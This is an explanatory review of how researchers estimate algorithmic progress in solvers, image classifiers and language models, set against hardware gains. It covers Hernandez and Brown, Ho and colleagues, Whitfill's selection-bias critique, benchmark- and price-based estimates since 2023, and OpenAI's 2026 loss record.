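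A rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling processor speed adds about 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites a 2022 study by Adamczewski that compared chess programs at a fixed clock speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software. The two estimates are fairly close, but neither converts easily into a speedup factor because each doubling of speed adds fewer points as programs get stronger.

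### Tuning to tests and to newer chips

Developers often know the test problems in advance. Koch and colleagues say that companies tuned their solvers considerably to the MIPLIB collections, which may exaggerate the progress. This effect seems smaller in the SAT competitions. Organisers generate new random problems each year, and Grace found that programs improved more on these than on the published problems that organisers reused. But random problems may have been easier to improve on, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

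Old programs are also at a disadvantage on new chips because they cannot use several cores, newer instructions or more than four gigabytes of memory unless someone rewrites them. Some of the gain from newer software comes only from this rewriting. Running new programs on old machines is often impossible. Koch and colleagues could not run the 2020 solvers on a computer from 2001 because the companies no longer made versions for 32-bit machines.

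Graphics processors are making such comparisons harder still. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used them, because the tables in these problems are mostly zeros and graphics processors work best on tables with few zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that they are now increasingly effective for linear programs. It puts the speedup of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at between a thousand and a million, from software and hardware together. The lower end matches Koch and colleagues' total. A solver written for graphics processors cannot run on a PC from 2001, and a solver from 2001 gains nothing from a graphics processor, so running each on the other's machine would not measure much of the improvement.

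## Neural networks from 2012 to 2023: computation needed for a fixed result

Old and new solvers are easy to compare because both reach the same answer. For neural networks, researchers fix a level of accuracy and count the computation each method needs to reach it. The claim that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) improves faster than hardware rests largely on three such studies, published between 2020 and 2024. Hernandez and Brown retrained old and new image classifiers. Erdil and Besiroglu, and later Ho and colleagues, collected published results and estimated the rate of progress statistically.

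### Retraining image classifiers to match AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, did so well on ImageNet that it set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown set their threshold at 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, the score of a standard reimplementation of AlexNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%.

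They then trained about fifteen later networks on the same 1.28 million photographs and noted when each reached the threshold. The computation is the operations per photograph, times the number of photographs, times the number of passes through them. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per photograph, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. AlexNet therefore used about 44 times as much computation (69.3 / 1.56).

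| Model | Year | Passes | Billion operations per photograph | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

A 44-fold gain over seven years is about 5.5 halvings of the computation needed, or roughly one every 16 months. Moore's law gives a factor of 11 over the same period.

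The table lists only the models that set a record for low computation, and many others did not. VGG-11, a 2014 network, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The 16-month figure therefore describes the best available method at each date, and a typical new network improved less.

Several choices affect the factor of 44. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, or a halving every 17 months. Hernandez and Brown also used different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They cut AlexNet's rate sharply every 30 passes, as in the original paper, but lowered it smoothly for the other networks they trained, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. EfficientNet's figure came from its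 developers, who had found the design with an automated search. The figure covers only the final training run, not the computation used in the search.

Other choices make the gain look smaller. Only AlexNet was designed to do its best at this level of accuracy; the later networks were designed for higher accuracy. The measurement also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's improvement over earlier methods. Nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach the same score, but Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities of this kind could represent a further gain of 100-fold or more. Starting from those older methods would be somewhat like measuring progress in a family of classical algorithms from brute force.

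### The comparison with hardware

OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, concluded in its announcement of the study that algorithmic progress had yielded larger gains than "classical hardware efficiency" on AI tasks with heavy recent investment. It used "Moore's law" to mean that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, and acknowledged that the actual trend had recently slowed.

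The assumption was about right for AI chips. The number of 32-bit calculations they could do per dollar grew about 39% a year between 2010 and 2023, or tenfold over seven years. But in the same period chip makers introduced matrix units that work with 16-bit numbers, which made a given chip about eight times as fast. Together, these give a hardware gain of roughly 80-fold, more than the 44-fold gain from algorithms. The 80-fold figure is generous because it relies on peak speeds and not every calculation can use 16-bit numbers. Still, the claim that algorithms improved more than hardware in image recognition seems to hold only if numerical precision stays fixed.

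Both kinds of gain were small next to the growth in spending. The largest training runs used about 300,000 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2012. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold algorithmic gain up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in "effective compute", the computation developers would have needed with 2012 methods. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work because it applies a gain measured on one image task to very different systems.

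### Other thresholds and other tasks

Hernandez and Brown's second threshold was 92.9% accuracy, the level of a 2015 network called ResNet-50. They give a halving time of 17 months for it, although the tenfold gain over four years would mean about 14. They also made rough estimates for three other tasks:

| Task | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation, from a 2014 model | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
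| English–French translation, from a 2016 model | 9 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| The board game Go | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| The video game Dota 2 | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days |

For the first row, the 2014 translation model took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. A 2017 transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total but matched the older model a fifth of the way through training, after 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The gain is the ratio of 4 × 10¹⁹ to 6.6 × 10¹⁷, or about 61.

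These rates are less reliable than the one for AlexNet. The Go and Dota 2 rates each compare a research group's system with an improved version that the same group trained soon after, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing such gains with those of a whole field. All the tasks had also attracted a lot of money, and researchers agreed that progress on them had been large.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu tested more thresholds using published ImageNet results. They measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess.

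| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The tenfold difference between thresholds comes almost entirely from the last row. An accuracy of 88% was close to the record at the time, so few models had reached it and the trend covers a short period. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by less than a third. The choice of threshold is therefore a serious problem mainly near the limit of what models can do.

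### Adding time to a scaling law

The threshold method uses only the models that reach one chosen score. To use all the published results at once, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. They started from a collection of 124 image classifiers and added to it. In the part of the formula that covers compute, each extra year adds 0.159 to a model's score, and each unit of the natural logarithm of compute adds 0.154. A year of progress is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

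e^(0.159/0.154) ≈ 2.8,

which corresponds to a halving time of about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of the data, a procedure called bootstrapping. The mean halving time was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. The slow end of this interval is slightly slower than Moore's law.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their estimate of nine months is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold, and retrained versions of old networks benefit from newer software. The samples also differ, since Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained networks and networks found by automated search, which excludes EfficientNet, the end point of Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain.

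Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They took the scaling law for loss and multiplied each of its two shrinking terms by a factor that falls with time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

As before, L is the loss, E its floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the rest of the formula:

- A and B set the size of the two terms.
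- α and β set how quickly the loss falls as the model and the text grow.
- Y is the publication date, and Y₀ is a fixed reference year.
- a and b set how quickly each term shrinks per year when N and D stay the same.

One year of progress multiplies the last term by e^(−b). Using k times as much text would multiply it by k^(−β). The two are equal when k = e^(b/β), so a year of progress is worth e^(b/β) times as much text. By the same reasoning, it is worth e^(a/α) times as many parameters. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply:

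annual factor = e^(a/α + b/β)

halving time in years = 0.693 / (a/α + b/β).

In the first version of the paper, the fitted values were α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. The ratios a/α and b/β are therefore 0.06 and 0.90, which sum to 0.96. The annual factor is e^0.96, or 2.6, and the halving time is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report the median of their bootstrap fits, which is slightly lower at 8.4 months.

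The estimated rate depends on ratios of very small numbers. With these values, doubling the training text shrinks the last term by 2.7%, and a year of progress shrinks it by 3.5%. If the true effect of doubling the text were 1.5 percentage points larger, the estimated rate of progress would fall by more than a third.

### Results for language models

The data came from about 200 papers and from tests that Ho and colleagues ran on 25 models. Each model had a score on at least one of three standard text collections: two sets of Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank. Of the more than 400 models, 231 had all the information the formula requires. Ho and colleagues used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate.

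They tried about 90 variants of the formula and compared them by repeatedly leaving out one model, fitting the formula to the rest and checking how well it predicted that model's loss. Their preferred variant lets A and B differ between the three collections but assumes the same rate of progress for all of them. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. It leaves out the floor E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data.

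The results changed somewhat between the first version and the one published at a conference in late 2024:

| | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Rate in the abstract | about 8 months (5 to 14) | about 8 months (2 to 22) |

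The best-known interval widened from 5–14 months to 2–22 months, even though Ho and colleagues describe the first as a 95% interval and the second as a 90% interval. This seems to be mainly because the two abstracts quote different rows of the table. The 5–14 month interval assumes that the preferred formula is right, while the 2–22 month interval is pooled across formulas to include uncertainty about which one to use. The pooled interval was already wide in the first version. Epoch AI adds that the later interval reflects updated data, and that a bug found in the original code did not change the results much.

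The wider interval makes the comparison with hardware less certain. At the slow end, a halving time of 22 months is an improvement by a factor of 1.46 a year, only slightly above the 1.41 of Moore's law and the 1.39 at which AI chips improved per dollar between 2010 and 2023. The central estimate of 2.8 is well above both hardware rates. At the fast end, a halving time of two months is a factor of 64 a year, but Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the extremely fast rates.

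A direct check gives a slower rate of progress than the formula. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues picked two older language models and looked for later ones that matched their loss with less compute. The compute needed halved every 12 months for one reference model and every 17 months for the other. The first version of the paper used three reference models and found halving times of 6, 7 and 15 months. Ho and colleagues prefer the formula because each of these trends rests on a handful of models.

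Changes in how researchers trained and tested models could also look like progress. A year of better methods reduces perplexity by about 10%, according to the estimate in the first version. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without increasing the total amount, lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. This 32% fall equals nearly four years of progress at 10% a year. Ho and colleagues expect this kind of change to have affected only a few models in their data, and most of the other differences they examined to be smaller or to act as random noise.

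The formula also can't show whether progress came from better use of text or better use of parameters. The fitted values suggest that almost all of it came from text, but neither effect is statistically significant in the first version. Progress comes mainly from text in some bootstrap fits and mainly from parameters in others, and only the total is fairly stable.

### How much of the improvement came from compute

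Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and more training text, and 5% to 40% to better methods. They calculated the shares with Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

It is difficult to separate the contributions of compute and better methods because each depends on which changes first. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would halve it, and better methods alone would reduce it by 30%. Together they would reduce it to 35.

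| Order of changes | Fall due to compute | Fall due to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first (100 → 50 → 35) | 50 | 15 |
| Methods first (100 → 70 → 35) | 35 | 30 |
| Average | 42.5 | 22.5 |

A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. Here compute gets 42.5 of the 65 points, or 65%, and methods get 35%. Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley values for model size, amount of text and efficiency, using their fitted formula to predict the perplexity at each step.

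| Models compared | Larger models | More text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 55% | 24% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) to Gopher (2021) | 69% | 18% | 14% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% |

The LSTM is a recurrent network, while Gopher (DeepMind) and GPT-2 (OpenAI) are large transformers. Methods account for a smaller share of the total in the later comparisons, although progress in methods was usually slightly faster in the later period when Ho and colleagues let the rate differ before and after a chosen year. They favor the explanation that spending on compute rose sharply around 2018, which increased compute's share.

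Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithms contributed more in image recognition, accounting for 25% to 70% of the improvement. Compute accounted for 30% to 55%, and additional images for most of the rest. Here too, algorithms' share was largest in the early years.

Compute can account for most of the gains even when methods improve faster than chips, because compute also grows with spending. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute for language models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. The amount of computation a dollar buys grew 39% a year, or only about 19-fold over that period. The remaining factor of roughly 50,000 came from larger budgets, longer training runs and fuller use of the chips.

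### The 22,000-fold total

The study's most quoted figure is that better methods improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This figure is inconsistent with the halving time of eight months and the study's period of 2012 to 2023, although people often combine the three. A factor of 22,000 is 14.4 halvings, which take 9.6 years at eight months each, while the study's period is 11 years.

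The 22,000-fold total covers nine years, because Ho and colleagues start counting in 2014, the date of the earliest model in their data with known training compute. It corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months, the pooled estimate in the conference version. Rounding the halving time to eight months nearly halves the total.

| Halving time | Total gain, 2014–2023 | Total gain, 2012–2023 |
|---|---|---|
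| 2 months | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 7.5 months | 22,000 | 200,000 |
| 8 months | 12,000 | 93,000 |
| 22 months | 30 | 64 |

The first and last rows use the ends of the published interval. The total could be anywhere from 30 to 18 quadrillion, so the estimate is very imprecise, although values in the middle are much more likely than those at the ends.

The 22,000-fold saving comes from compounding the yearly rate, which assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues note that no pair of models in their data shows a saving of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. To show the full saving directly, someone would have had to train a model with 2014 methods on 22,000 times the compute that a 2023 model needs for the same result, and few early researchers could have afforded that.

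Ho and colleagues doubt this assumption themselves. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a very large one. They estimate that the switch to the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 10, with a 90% interval of 4 to 35. On a logarithmic scale, that is 23% of the 22,000-fold total, which leaves a factor of more than 2,000 to other improvements. Gundlach and colleagues later ran experiments to find out where such a large gain could have come from.

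### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues' formula includes the year of publication but not who trained the model, so it treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could seriously bias the results, because laboratories decide how much compute and text to use partly based on how good their methods are.

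Suppose two laboratories publish models in the same year, and the richer one has both more text and better methods. Its model has a lower loss for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole difference to the text, so the estimate of β is too high. Training sets also grew from year to year, so an inflated β attributes too much of the improvement over time to this growth and too little to better methods. If better-funded laboratories have better methods, the true rate of progress is therefore higher than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

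The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with much better methods may already have the leading model and see no need to collect more text, while a weaker rival tries to catch up by training on a lot of text. Extra text then appears to help very little, so the estimate of β is too low and progress looks faster than it was.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and training-set sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year and varied the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the amount of text it trained on. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

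Some evidence suggests that the real bias makes progress look too fast. Experiments that held the method fixed and varied only the scale of training gave a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate is about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is b divided by β, using 0.37 would make it about nine times slower. The halving time would rise from eight months to about six years, or a gain of 12% a year. Progress in language models would then be much slower than in AI chips, contrary to the claim that deep learning outpaces hardware. It would also be slightly slower than in the median classical algorithm family on problems of a million items.

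Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate, and it is probably too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap in β, and suggest that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with different exponents have similar slopes. The missing floor E may also matter. In the experiments, β describes only the part of the loss above the floor, whereas in Ho and colleagues' preferred formula it describes the whole loss. If the loss is 3 and the floor is 2, removing a fifth of the part above the floor lowers the whole loss by only 7%. Leaving out the floor would therefore make the estimate of β too small, but it would shrink b in much the same way, so the ratio between them would change little. When Ho and colleagues included a floor, the halving time was 8.8 months, but the fitted floor was close to zero, so this was a weak test.

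Ho responded in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. He accepted that the assumption of equal methods is "clearly false" and said the objection could be "quite a devastating rebuttal". The true rate, he agreed, could be up to nine times slower. He still thinks that the compute needed for a given result falls several-fold each year, because different approaches all suggest rapid progress and the results for image recognition agree.

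The agreement between approaches is only partly reassuring, because most of them also rely on published models, and Whitfill argues that the same problem affects almost every estimate of this kind. Hernandez and Brown largely avoid it because they trained the networks on the same photographs and counted the operations directly, so they didn't need to separate the effect of methods from the effect of scale. Their rate of 68% a year is well below the 183% estimated for language models but well above the 12% that the ninefold correction would imply. Their measurement covers one task at a fairly low accuracy, so it can't show how fast language models improved.

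Whitfill suggests two ways to get a more reliable answer. Researchers could run experiments in which they assign the methods and the compute themselves, or they could look for events that changed how much compute a laboratory had without affecting its methods, such as an unexpected delay in a chip delivery.

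## Estimates for language models since 2023

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and measures them by loss. Loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a large second stage, post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Since 2024 developers have used it to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Post-training can raise test scores a lot while barely changing the loss, so researchers now measure recent progress by benchmark scores and prices. In late 2026 two leading developers also published their own loss records.

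### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by fitting the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If one model was tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one, we can use the formula to compare them through other models that were tested on both.

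On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65. The most capable models gained about 0.55 a year. Some of that came from more training compute and some from better methods, which the study separates with a second formula:

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the capability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the study compares models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Once k is known, each model's b follows from its capability and its compute. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying training compute by

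e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The main estimate is therefore a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, or a halving every 4.6 months. The rest of the yearly gain, about 0.25, would require training compute to grow 4.5-fold a year. This is at least consistent with Epoch AI's direct estimates of that growth, which are between fourfold and fivefold.

The estimate's weak point is k, which is based on only 12 models. If k is lower, extra compute adds less capability, so more of the progress must come from better methods. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly reduction in the compute needed, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 0.12 and a 20-fold reduction. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by compute alone would take about 190 times as much compute with a k of 0.20 and about 6,300 times as much with a k of 0.12.

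Other ways of handling the data also change the result:

| Method | Reduction in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Following the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| One k for all models, most capable models | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One k for all models, most efficient models | 3.5 times | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | about 10 times | 2 to 400 |

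Fitting one k to all models gives the lowest rates, which are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. All versions that use the second formula also assume that a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

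### Lines through the cheapest models

The direct comparison in the last row needs no estimate of k. An analyst chooses a score and lists the models that reached it, keeping only those that took less training compute than every previously released model that reached it. The analyst then plots the logarithm of compute against release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the yearly reduction in compute.

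Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took the compute figures from Epoch AI and the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median reduction across the different scores was 16-fold a year, and an average with his own weights was about 60-fold. The individual lines show how uncertain both figures are:

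| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70 times |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2 times |

The line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The tenfold drop reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies rather than a week of progress in training methods. Because the releases were so close together, it converts to an enormous yearly rate. Without this line, the weighted average would fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

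Lines with few points also give unstable estimates. Depending on which of the three models on the line for a score of 10 is removed, the estimate ranges from 1.2-fold to about ten million-fold a year. The median of 16 is more reliable than the average because a single extreme line barely affects it. The median stayed the same when Scher left out both Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, while the weighted average fell to 44.

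Comparing two models from the same developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, avoids some of these problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall roughly 40-fold a year, though this estimate comes from only one pair of models.

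### Distillation, private figures and test preparation

Part of the measured saving in compute may come from compute that the estimates leave out. In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which a developer without a teacher would also need.

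Whether to count the saving from distillation depends on the question. Scher includes distilled models because he wants to know how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability, and in practice they can use existing models to do so. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude them from their main estimate because they want to know how capability relates to the compute used in a model's own training run. Including them lowered the estimate only from sixfold to fivefold. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the main sample.

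Most leading developers also keep their training compute private. Analysts either estimate it or leave the model out, and leaving out an efficient early model can make a trend line too steep. For example, OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute. Including it would have made the later fall in required compute look smaller. Errors in the estimates matter just as much, because the method selects the models that appear to have used the least compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year until he corrected the figures for a few models.

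Outside estimates of the compute behind leading models may be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people often overestimate it for the company's Claude models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. Overestimating compute for the first model on a trend line makes progress look faster, while overestimating it for the last makes progress look slower.

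Test scores can also rise for reasons other than general capability. Developers may tune newer models to popular benchmarks, and test questions gradually leak into training data. Reasoning also raises scores by using more computation on each answer. On the index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 with reasoning and 41 without. A count of training compute leaves out the extra computation needed for those nine points each time the model runs.

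Ho weighed these problems in the Epoch AI essay in February 2026, and his best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes post-training, which most of the published estimates don't capture fully. The interval is a personal judgement, and he says it could change from day to day. Even its lower bound of 2 is higher than the factor of 1.49 by which AI chips' performance per dollar improved each year from 2023 to 2025.

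One of Ho's checks gives a rate slower than tenfold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho uses the relationship between compute and scores in older GPT models to estimate a gain of two- to fivefold a year. He also finds a tenfold rate hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient. He thinks better training data, including text written by other models, explains much of the gain.

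Scher himself expected a higher figure for the year after his study, about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The two judgements overlap almost completely, so they differ less than the headline figures of 6 and 60 do.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Prices are public even when training compute is not. Developers charge by the token, so an analyst can work out what it costs to reach a given score on a benchmark and follow that cost over time. The price of an answer has three parts:

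price = computation per answer × cost of computation × markup.

Only the computation per answer depends on algorithms. Suppose the price of running a benchmark falls from $60 one year to $10 the next, a factor of 6. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar in the second year, hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4. If competition also pushes the provider's price down from 1.75 times its cost to 1.25 times, the lower markup accounts for another factor of 1.4. Better algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 3.

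*The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Hans Gundlach, makes this kind of correction using real prices. For leading models, the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. To limit the effect of markups, the study then includes only open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than its own costs. Dividing the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware prices gives algorithmic progress of about threefold a year.

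Prices per token have fallen much faster. OpenAI has called a 40-fold drop per year a reasonable estimate for a given level of intelligence, and an Epoch AI analysis found yearly drops of 9-, 40- and 900-fold for three levels of capability. But a price per token doesn't account for how many tokens the model needs. The two Qwen models cost about the same per token, but the newer one is more expensive to use because it writes many more tokens for each answer, even though it was much cheaper to train. *The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by measuring the cost of running the whole benchmark.

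The threefold estimate measures gains in running models, which can differ a lot from gains in training them. The computation for training grows with both parameters and training tokens (6 × N × D), but producing one token takes only about 2 × N FLOP. A developer can therefore train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
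| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Computation per token of output | 140 billion FLOP | 16 billion FLOP |

If both models reached the same score, the cost of running a model at that level would have fallen almost ninefold, while the training compute rose by about a fifth. Progress would then be rapid when measured by price, but absent when measured by the least compute needed to train a model to that score. For Qwen the difference is reversed, with more progress in training compute than in price. Estimates of threefold progress a year for running models and tenfold for training them can therefore both be right.

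The correction for markups is also incomplete. A company may sell access below cost to win customers, and it can change its prices without changing its technology. Some of the threefold gain may also come from software that uses each chip more efficiently, for example by answering many users' questions together, which helps very little with training.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5, figures that developers usually keep secret. Each model was tested after pretraining on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of the training data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers' models and for setting shared safety standards.

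GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, which began to produce major results in mathematics, had a loss of about 0.76. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the right next token a probability of 40%, and the later model 47%.

Loss did not fall at a steady rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. The fit excludes an unreleased model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*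 (2026).

The slow rate is an average of one large drop and a long plateau. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released a few months apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

### Why loss alone does not measure algorithmic progress

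A lower loss can come from better methods, better data or more compute, and OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much loss had fallen at a given level of compute.

Converting the loss into compute also requires knowing the loss's floor. The table below gives a rough illustration, starting from a loss of 0.90 and using the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models. Effective compute again combines actual compute with the gain from better methods and data.

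| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute at 0.022 a year | Growth at 0.156 a year | Share of the faster growth due to methods and data, if actual compute grew fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 times | 8 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 25 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 200 times | 40 times |

The same loss record could therefore reflect slower algorithmic progress than Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, or much faster progress. If compute grew 25-fold instead of fivefold, and the loss floor is 0.3, compute alone would explain all of the improvement. The exponent is also uncertain, because it comes from much smaller models and a different kind of text.

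The same problem appears in reverse before 2026. At 0.022 a year, effective compute grew by less than a factor of two a year under any of these floors. Taken literally, that would mean methods barely improved, which conflicts with every other estimate for the period. OpenAI probably put its gains elsewhere. It may have used better methods to make its base models cheaper to run, and it was putting much of its effort into post-training.

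### What changed in 2026

If better pretraining methods caused the break, algorithmic progress has sped up sharply. Pachocki suggests that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably follow as soon as 2027. AI models now do part of the research, which could help sustain an acceleration.

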